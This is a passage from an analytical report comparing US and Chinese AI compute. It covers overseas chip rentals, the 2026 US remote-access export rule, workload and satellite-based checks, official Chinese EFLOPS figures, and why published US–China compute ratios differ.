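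Developers can also rent chips from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. The deal does not change the American total, but an analyst who adds the chips Anthropic uses to the chips xAI owns would count Colossus 1 twice.

Comparing developers assumes that each country's labs use compute separately, which may not be true in a crisis. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at 9 to 1 and considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. At the end of 2025, the five American labs used 6.1 million H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese companies together had access to 2.8 million. Pooling would cut the American lead to 2.2 to 1, and China's pool would be larger than any one American lab's compute. This extreme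 case assumes that China could take every chip away from its present work and overcome the difficulty of running one project across many kinds of hardware and many locations, some of them abroad.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Reported deals show the practice is widespread. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement from December 2025 that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

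Individual deals are small compared with the estimated total. Tencent's 15,000 B200s amount to 34,000 to 38,000 H100e, so it would take nearly 30 such deals to reach a million. The cloud companies know how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones, none would say. In August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

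| Estimate | Date it describes | Rented compute (H100e) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | May 2026 | 670,000 | Rentals that journalists and companies have reported |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1,026,000 (600,000–1,800,000) | Known projects plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| King, upper bound | Chips sold through 2025 | about 9,000,000 | All compute commercially available to rent |
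| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | about 1,700,000–2,500,000, converted from 670,000 B300e | Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The number 670,000 appears in two of these estimates in different units. Pilz and Khan's figure is 2.5 to 3.8 times King's lower bound. Growth could explain part of the difference, since their projection is for the end of a year in which Epoch AI expected the world's compute to roughly triple again.

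**ChinaTalk's estimate**, which it calls "the mother of all uncertainties", comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each cluster that Chinese companies had built or reserved abroad. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. Other ranges, based on tender documents and press reports, covered Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and rentals in American, European and other Asian data centers. The simulation then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. As with smuggling, that factor is little more than a guess.

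**King's upper bound** starts from the world total and removes compute that Chinese companies could not be renting:

1. About 20 million H100e were sold from 2022 through 2025.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
3. Removing the compute that cloud companies supply to leading American labs leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers, whom Epoch AI groups together as "Other", reduces this to about 9 million.

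The 9 million is the size of the rental market, not an estimate of China's share, since banks, retailers, universities and smaller AI companies around the world rent from the same providers. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound if press reports are accurate. King also attributes the 16 million in step 2 to American cloud providers, although it includes the "Other" group, whose members are not all American. The five large companies in Epoch AI's count own about 14 million H100e, or about 12 million without Meta, which uses its chips mainly for its own products.

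Analysts also disagree about how much renting adds to China's compute. King calculates that a million rented H100e would raise it by at least 80%, which implies that China has no more than 1.25 million of its own. ChinaTalk counts 1.82 million H100e inside China, and the roughly one million it counts as rented add 56% to that. King says that 670,000 rented H100e would add more than 60%, but they would add only 37% to ChinaTalk's count.

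The delay in sending data between China and a data center abroad is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk cites it. During training, the chips exchange results with one another inside the data center, and developers in China only have to send the training data and instructions and collect the finished model. A reader who made this point in a comment on the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train abroad, which counts against ChinaTalk's view. Rented chips may be China's best for training, since many are Blackwells in large modern clusters.

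### Counting a rented chip once

An analyst who adds rented chips to China's total must also remove them from the American total if they are in it. One chip cannot do a Chinese and an American company's work at the same moment. The correct calculation is:

**US lead by use = (US total − rented chips included in it) ÷ (chips in China + rented chips)**

This example uses ChinaTalk's figures and, for simplicity, counts every chip outside China as American. Of 20 million H100e, 1.82 million are in China, and Chinese companies rent another 1.03 million.

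| Treatment of rented chips | US total (million H100e) | China's total (million H100e) | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted only for the United States | 18.2 | 1.8 | 10.0 to 1 |
| Counted for both | 18.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 to 1 |
| Counted only for China | 17.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 to 1 |

The first ratio compares the countries by where the chips are located, and the last by who uses them. The middle ratio is wrong because it counts the rented chips for both countries, so its totals add up to 21 million H100e, a million more than exist. The error is small here because a million H100e is a small part of the American total, but it grows with the amount rented. If Chinese companies rented King's upper bound of 9 million H100e, counting those chips for both countries would give the United States a lead of 1.7 to 1, although China would be ahead by use, with 10.8 million H100e to 9.2 million.

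How much to subtract from the American total depends on how the analyst calculated it. If the total covers everything American companies own, the analyst needs to subtract ByteDance's chips in Johor, because the provider, Oracle, is American, but not Tencent's B200s, whose provider is Japanese. If the total covers only chips located in the United States, neither deal requires a subtraction. If it is the world total minus China's chips, both do.

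How to count rented chips in foreign data centers also depends on the type of contract. ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably use some of the same data centers. That is true of chips rented by the hour, which an analyst should divide according to who actually uses them. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Only those customers can use the chips during that time, so an analyst should count all of the reserved capacity as Chinese.

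American companies also use data centers abroad, which a comparison by use should also include. Pilz and Khan's ratios suggest that this has a large effect. Adding the available estimates for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips through 2025 to those for 2026 gives very roughly 3.6 million H100e in China, or 950,000 B300e. Pilz and Khan's ratio of 11 to 1 by location would then put about 10.5 million B300e in the United States. Adding 670,000 rented B300e to the Chinese side alone would reduce the lead to 6.5 to 1. Pilz and Khan's ratio by use is 8.1 to 1, which requires an American total of about 13 million B300e, a quarter more than in the comparison by location. This is probably because American companies use far more compute abroad than foreign companies use in the United States.

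The 950,000 B300e figure is uncertain, but the conclusion does not depend much on its exact value. If the American total were the same in both comparisons, China would need almost 1.9 million B300e installed, about twice what the estimates support.

### The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, American export controls covered chips but generally not their use from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer that was not allowed to buy them.

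The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this, effective November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case. A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if the data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

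Data centers that already served these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that, those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports. Most existing rentals could therefore still be running at the end of 2026, the date of Pilz and Khan's projection.

The rule sets the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 200 B300s. ByteDance's B200s in Norway total about six times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s total about 45 times. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centers. Those chips would be enough to serve models but of little use for training a leading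 one.

Two features of the rule complicate a count of accessible compute. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, so ByteDance could keep large numbers of chips abroad for TikTok. Those chips would count as compute that a Chinese company uses, but not as compute for developing leading models. Second, the rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers, and the bureau describes its target as overseas data centers, so it probably does not cover chips that have never left the United States. Chinese companies may rent some of those as well.

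The bureau also began requiring a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The same rule formally rescinded the January 2025 AI diffusion framework, which the department had never enforced.

Suppliers had already begun to limit Chinese rentals. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Within a week of the rule taking effect, B300 rental prices were falling and Asian data centers were looking for American customers, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. Other owners may be selling their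 chips. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale and that one seller, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule.

The effect on the American lead depends on where these chips go. If other customers took over all 670,000 B300e that Chinese companies rent, the lead by use would rise from 8.1 to 1 to about 14 to 1, based on the same rough figure of 950,000 B300e inside China. The lead by location would not change. If smugglers instead brought all the chips into China, the lead by location would fall from 11 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, while the lead by use would stay at 8.1 to 1.

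## Checks from workloads, electric power and official totals

Every chip count for China depends on guesses about smuggling, rentals or factory output. Analysts can check these counts against evidence that does not start from chips: the AI work that China does, the electric power its data centers can supply, and the totals its government publishes.

### ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads

A day after its chip count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by another author, who worked backward from demand. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had reached about 2.8 million H100e.

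| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference chips working at any moment | Sum over all uses | 237,000 |
| Inference chips installed | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Training chips installed | 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | Sum of the two lines above, before rounding | 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 237,000 H100e estimate is a sum of separate guesses. The largest, 50,000 H100e, is for businesses that use AI models through an API. It starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organizations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, processing those tokens takes about 41,000 H100e. The author added a rough allowance for other American providers and put Chinese demand at 40% of that total. Another 45,000 H100e is for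 surveillance, military and industrial systems, and the author trusts this number least.

The training figure starts from DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.788 million H800-hours. The author raised this by half, believing that Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute, and then estimated how many such runs about 20 developers carry out in a year. The author also assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, which gives 2,336 working hours per chip.

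The last division affects the total most. If 10% of the fleet is working instead of 20%, the total doubles to 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it falls to 1.9 million. ChinaTalk took the 10% to 30% range from conversations with experts and from figures that others had proposed. The 55% figure also has a range, from 40% to 70%. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives a total between 1.6 million and 7.2 million H100e, even if the workload estimates are exactly right.

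### Whether the calculation counts idle time twice

ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment, so the number divided by it should include only working chips. The 558,000 also includes idle chips: 194,000 H100e waiting for inference requests, and training clusters that are unused for eight months of the year. ChinaTalk lists training hardware idle between runs as one reason the 20% is so low, so it counts at least that idle time twice.

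Redoing the calculation with only the chips in use gives a smaller fleet. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours, which keeps an average of 34,000 H100e busy over the 8,760 hours in a year. Inference adds 237,000, for a total of 271,000. If 20% of the fleet is in use on average, the whole fleet is 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million. Varying the share in use from 30% to 10% gives a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. With a fleet of 2.8 million, less than 10% of China's compute would be in use on average.

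The second division would be valid if the 20% meant the share of chips in service. But then 80% of China's chips would be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve, and installation delays explain only part of that. Even if every chip took two quarters to install, about 60% of the chips sold worldwide through 2025 would have been in service at the end of the year. If 60% of China's chips were in service, the 558,000 would imply a fleet of only 930,000.

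The match between ChinaTalk's two estimates is weak evidence that either is right, because another equally defensible utilization figure would have changed the second by a million H100e or more. The two estimates may also cover different chips. The chip count includes about a million H100e rented abroad, while the reasons for the low 20% utilization figure, such as purchases still in transit, apply to chips that China has bought. Excluding the rented chips leaves a comparable count of about 1.8 million H100e.

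### Token counts as a test of the workload figure

Chinese officials publish the number of tokens the country uses, which allows a rough check of the workload estimate of 237,000 H100e. Daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to figures from the head of the National Data Administration that the Fujian provincial government (2026) published. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, 140 trillion a day would need 7.3 million H100e running continuously. That is 31 times the workload estimate and far more than anyone thinks China has.

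The main problem is probably ChinaTalk's rate of 222 tokens per second. DeepSeek's H800s could read up to 4,026 tokens of new input per second. ChinaTalk also applies its rate inconsistently. It estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, would need about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would need about 470,000 H100e, twice the workload estimate. Using 470,000 in the rest of ChinaTalk's calculation would give a fleet of 4.9 million.

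The official token counts are an uncertain standard. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports a government survey that found about 21,100 trillion tokens were used in 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day. Even a steady rise in daily use from 1 trillion to 100 trillion would average only about 50 trillion, and the exponential growth that officials describe would average about 21 trillion. The survey and the daily figures may count different things. If the counts include input that a system has already processed and stored, many of the tokens need almost no computing.

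Token growth is also a poor guide to how many chips China will need. ChinaTalk calculates that if inference demand grew fivefold in 2026, China would need a fleet of 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Estimates of purchases, smuggling and production put its installed compute at very roughly 3.6 million H100e by then. China could meet that demand only if each chip processed far more tokens than before.

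### Idle data centers

Chinese government bodies acknowledge that some of the country's AI data centers have too little work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) found that the load on AI computing centers varied widely, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to become more useful. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026) describes customers' trouble finding spare compute, getting their work sent to it and using it well. Zheng and Mou's *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* lists utilization among the things that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and one of China's main data-center hubs, must still improve.

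Some operators do much better. A Shenzhen company that distributes work across five types of chip reported resource utilization of 78%, according to CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025). Large internet companies that serve their own users also have more reason to keep their chips busy than a local government that built a center to attract industry. A national average has to include both kinds of operator, and none of this evidence is precise enough to choose between 10% and 30%.

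Published "utilization" rates in Chinese statistics can mislead because they often measure the use of racks, not chips. The Beijing municipal government defines a data center's utilization as the number of racks in use divided by the total number. A rack full of idle chips counts as in use, so a rate of 76% is compatible with a fleet utilization of 20%.

Idle chips affect the comparison with the United States only if the share of chips sitting idle differs between the two countries. If American operators kept 40% of their chips working and Chinese operators 20%, the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute would be twice the ratio of chips.

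### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of a data center's cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment it can run. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI researchers Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, and estimated how much heat the units could remove.

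The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. In some images, water vapor above a tower or colored ghosting around the fan blades showed that a building was running. Three of the four were running by August 2026, and the researchers expected the last to start by December.

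Epoch AI's directory of data centers supplies the remaining inputs for the conversion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone.

1. 286 MW × 76% gives about 217 MW for the four buildings.
2. The three buildings in operation account for 170 MW of this.
3. Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, or one chip for every 1.5 kilowatts.
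4. At about 0.76 H100e for each 910C and less than half that for each 910B, the chips come to about 81,000 H100e.

The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Images of cooling towers cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Epoch AI's own data on Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. This makes the estimate only partly independent of chip counts. It passes a basic plausibility check, since it implies that Horinger used 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March.

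Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, which would have about 1.1 million H100e. They searched China's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites does not give a national ratio, because Horinger holds less than 5% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, and most of the rest is in places that nobody has measured from space.

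### Why equal megawatts are not equal compute

A megawatt supports very different amounts of compute depending on the chips. The table compares the chips now at Horinger with those in a planned Huawei building and with Nvidia's Blackwells, assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per Blackwell.

| Chips | Kilowatts per H100e | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger now (mostly 910C) | 2.1 | 48,000 |
| Horinger's planned building (950DT) | 3.6 | 27,000 |
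| Blackwells in GB200 or GB300 systems | 0.8 | 127,000 |

With the same power, Blackwells would provide 2.7 times as much compute as Horinger's present chips. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because the 2-kilowatt figure for a Blackwell includes cooling and the megawatt figure for Horinger does not. If Colossus 2 contained only Blackwells, their efficiency would explain a factor of 2.7 in its 14-fold lead, and its larger power supply the remaining factor of about five.

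Power can be a misleading measure of growth in compute. Epoch AI expects the planned building to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs. It would raise the campus's power by 63%, from 216 to 351 MW, but its compute by only 36%, from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e. The 950DT looks this inefficient partly because H100e doesn't count strengths such as memory bandwidth. In memory bandwidth, the new building would equal about 90,000 H100s, and it would use slightly less power per unit of bandwidth than the 910Cs do.

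National electricity figures measure AI compute even less well. CAICT's 2025 report on the computing economy estimates that China's data centers used 166 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of 19 gigawatts. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, that much power would run 9 million H100e, several times what China had. Most of the electricity must have gone to ordinary servers, storage and cooling.

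Power could still affect how fast each country's compute grows. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. They cite Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because of its electricity. That would require enough chips to use the electricity, and the chips' efficiency would affect how much compute it yields. If Horinger used its present power for Blackwells, it would have about a fifth of Colossus 2's compute instead of 7%.

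### What China's official total measures

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power" (智能算力). According to Gao (2026), *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, the National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 exaFLOPS, or EFLOPS) at the end of 2025 and specified FP16 precision. One EFLOPS is a million TFLOP/s, so dividing by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s at FP16 gives 1.6 million H100e.

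The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology updates its total for China's intelligent computing capacity during the year. The latest total is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year (Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). Earlier totals were 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025 (Huanqiu, 2025, *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS*) and 1,882 EFLOPS, reported in 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*). The ministry's five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 (Cui, 2026, *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发*).

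| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | H100e, if dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 760,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

Only the March and December 2025 figures are explicitly in FP16. The others fit the same series, so they are probably FP16 too, though the 2030 target could use a different format. The announcements also don't specify whether throughput is dense or sparse. If operators reported the sparse ratings that Nvidia advertises, the H100e figures would be half as large.

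The definition of the chips is broad. The Beijing municipal government's glossary describes an intelligent computing center as one built on GPUs, FPGAs (chips that users can rewire for a task) and similar processors, and lists graphics and physical simulation among the chips' uses. The national total may therefore include weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. It presumably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since those are not part of the country's infrastructure. It could include smuggled chips if their owners report them.

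Despite these uncertainties, the central estimates for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips add up to roughly 2 million H100e in China in early 2026, close to the official total of 1.9 million for March. This agreement is better evidence than the match between ChinaTalk's two estimates, because the official total does not depend on a guess about utilization. It would be weaker evidence if the official total included weak cards that happened to offset the smuggled chips it missed.

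The government's figures for growth are less reliable than its totals. The official total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 810,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's production and of smuggling add up to only about a million H100e for the whole year. Some of the jump may come from better counting. In September 2025, CAICT admitted in its report on the computing economy that government statistics could not keep up with the growth and that officials had long lacked a clear baseline. Gao (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that a state platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS in December. That is just over half of the official total, assuming both figures use FP16.

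The same platform could schedule only 96,000 PFLOPS. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a later figure of 110,000 PFLOPS. Both figures measure the capacity to which the platform can assign work, not the share of China's compute in use.

The 2030 target is modest if it is measured in FP16. China's compute would need to grow by only about 37% a year from September 2026 to reach it. At the past year's growth rate, China would reach the target in early 2028. The target is only half of the roughly 20 million H100e that companies around the world had bought by the end of 2025.

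### Two official series that look alike

An older official series also uses EFLOPS but measures something different. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives China's total computing power at the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS in FP32, a 32-bit format. Intelligent computing made up 90 EFLOPS of that, according to an article published by the Fujian provincial government (2025). The newer series stood at 748 EFLOPS three months later.

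The official figure for China's AI compute rose eightfold in the three months to March 2025, mostly because the units changed from FP32 to FP16. AI chips are much faster at FP16. An A100, for example, performs 16 times as many operations per second on its FP16 matrix units as in ordinary FP32. Gu (2025) reports estimates by IDC and the server maker Inspur that confirm this explanation. They put China at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, close to the official 748 for March 2025.

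The older series can also make China appear to have far exceeded its plans. A 2023 government plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it for intelligent computing. Comparing this target with the 1,590 EFLOPS reported for 2025 would mix different number formats and kinds of chip.

### Official shares of world computing power

CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) estimates that China had 435 EFLOPS of computing power in 2023, or 31% of the world total. By that estimate, even if the United States had all of the other 69%, it would have led China by only 2.2 to 1.

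The gap is this narrow mainly because CAICT counts general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. Its total covers 21.9 million general-purpose servers and 1.14 million AI servers shipped over six years. An earlier edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, used servers in the same way and left out personal computers and phones. General-purpose servers supply a third of the 435 EFLOPS. They run websites, databases and office software but are of little use for training a large model, and US controls on AI chips do not stop China from buying most of them.

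The number format probably narrows the gap further. Two-thirds of 435 EFLOPS, divided among 1.14 million AI servers, is about 250 TFLOP/s per server. A single A100 is rated at 312 TFLOP/s in FP16, and an AI server often holds eight such chips. Either most of these servers were weak, or CAICT measured them in FP32. AI chips outperform ordinary processors by much less in FP32 than in FP16, so measuring in FP32 reduces the apparent advantage of the country with more AI chips.

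CAICT's method also favors countries that have been buying servers for years, because it adds up shipments without subtracting machines that are no longer in use. The same report gives 230 EFLOPS for China's computing infrastructure in 2023, little more than half the figure based on shipments.

The estimate is also old. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so most of today's AI compute did not exist in 2023. China's official AI total grew 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. If both rates continued, China's share of the world's AI compute would shrink by about a quarter each year. At the end of 2025, the government's figure of 1.6 million H100e equaled about 8% of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, far below the 31% that CAICT gave for computing power of all kinds.

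## Why published US–China ratios differ so widely

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 3:1 to nearly 200:1. Most of this spread comes from differences in what analysts count, and adjusting for those differences can turn one published figure into another. Uncertainty about how many chips China has explains a smaller part.

### Chip counts, supercomputers and customs records

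One of the lowest ratios comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a lead of 3.1 to 1. The paper notes that American chips are more powerful but does not adjust the ratio for this. ChinaTalk's tallies of chips inside China add up to a similar 4.8 million, equal to 1.82 million H100e, or 0.38 H100e per chip. If the 14.3 million American chips made up the rest of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, they averaged 1.27 H100e each, and counting in H100e instead of chips raises the lead from about 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

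The CSIS and ChinaTalk counts of Chinese chips agree partly by coincidence, because their differences offset each other. CSIS includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times as many as ChinaTalk, but leaves out smuggled chips and those from every Chinese designer except Huawei.

CSIS also compares exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) and gets a ratio of 30 to 1. It credits five American labs with 8,840 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, from 2.21 million H100s at 4 PFLOP/s each, and divides this by China's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS. But 4 PFLOP/s is the H100's sparse FP8 rating, while the Chinese target comes from the older official series, which uses FP32 and includes ordinary servers. At dense FP16, the American chips provide 2,186 EFLOPS. China's official AI total in that format was 748 EFLOPS at the end of March 2025, so the ratio falls to 2.9. That ratio still compares five labs with a whole country, so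 it understates the national gap.

A ratio of 5 to 1 comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources and found about 500 large AI systems built since 2019. As of March 2025, the United States hosted 75% of these systems' combined 16-bit performance and China 15%. The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

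Partial coverage does not bias a ratio if it is equally partial for both countries. Otherwise, the error follows a simple formula:

**Observed ratio = true ratio × (share of American capacity covered ÷ share of Chinese capacity covered)**

If the dataset covered 15% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 3.3 to 1. With those percentages reversed, it would be 7.5 to 1. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions:

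- **Secrecy in China.** Federal Reserve (2026) staff used a later version of the data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.
- **The size threshold.** A system had to have at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. In March 2025 that was about 2,000 H100e, so a new Chinese data center with 10,000 H20s would not have qualified.
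- **Google's chips.** Google publishes little about where it installs its TPUs, so the dataset misses many of them. This lowers the American share.

Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. The dataset's age is a bigger problem, because the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also gives the United States five times China's compute and puts China at 15% of the world total.

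Customs records provide broader coverage. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use trade data to estimate where they end up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about 7 to 1. China's share of the number of chips was higher, at about 18%.

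Counting chips by owner gives China an even smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to 14%. The two estimates are close for the chips they both include. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total. The rest of its 14% is smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers and rented chips, all of which the ownership figure omits.

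### Estimates from companies and officials

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude" (10 to 100 times). The translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives no unit, and "ours" could refer to either China or Alibaba.

Lin went on to say that American companies put a great deal of compute into research, while serving customers takes up most of his own lab's. This might explain why the gap looks so large from inside a lab. If American companies had ten times as much compute in total and used 40% of it for research, while Chinese companies used 10% of theirs, the American lead in research compute would be 40 to 1.

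Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said China is "right behind us", but he gave no ratio. Blablová and Rahman quote the remark and reply that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

The US Commerce Department asserted in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but it has not given a ratio. McGuire cites this figure along with Huang's statement that Nvidia would make four to five million chips, 80% of them Blackwells according to separate reporting. If Nvidia made 4.5 million and all the Chinese chips were Ascend 910Cs, the ratio would be about 22 to 1 in chips and 63 to 1 in H100e. Using Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output instead lowers the H100e ratio to 19 to 1. The department's number may cover only chips with all-Chinese parts, so the higher ratio is a poor measure of what Huawei produced.

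Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, in line with the customs data. The spending ratio is similar. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027.

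### The main ratios side by side

Where a source gives shares or totals instead of a ratio, the table divides one by the other.

| US lead | Source | What it compares | Unit and format | Stock or flow | Boundary | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | CSIS | American chips, Chinese chips | Unweighted chips | Stock, end of 2025 (projected) | Chips available to each country, without smuggled chips or foreign clouds | No range |
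| 5 to 1 | Pilz and colleagues | 75% and 15% of known systems | 16-bit throughput | Stock, March 2025 | Location | Covers 10–20% of capacity |
| 6 to 1 | ChinaTalk | Rest of the world, China | H100e, 8-bit | Stock, early 2026 | Use | 3 to 10, from China's range |
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, customs data | 72% and about 10% of compute | Share of compute | All additions since 2022 | Location | No range in the announcement |
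| 8.1 to 1 | Pilz and Khan | United States, China | B300e | Stock, end of 2026 (projected) | Use (11 to 1 by location) | 6 to 18 for the top five developers |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | United States, China | AI compute, format not stated | Stock, October 2026 | National | No range |
| About 14 to 1 | Epoch AI, owners | Five American companies, all Chinese companies | H100e, 8-bit | Stock, end of 2025 | Ownership, without smuggled chips | No range for the ratio |
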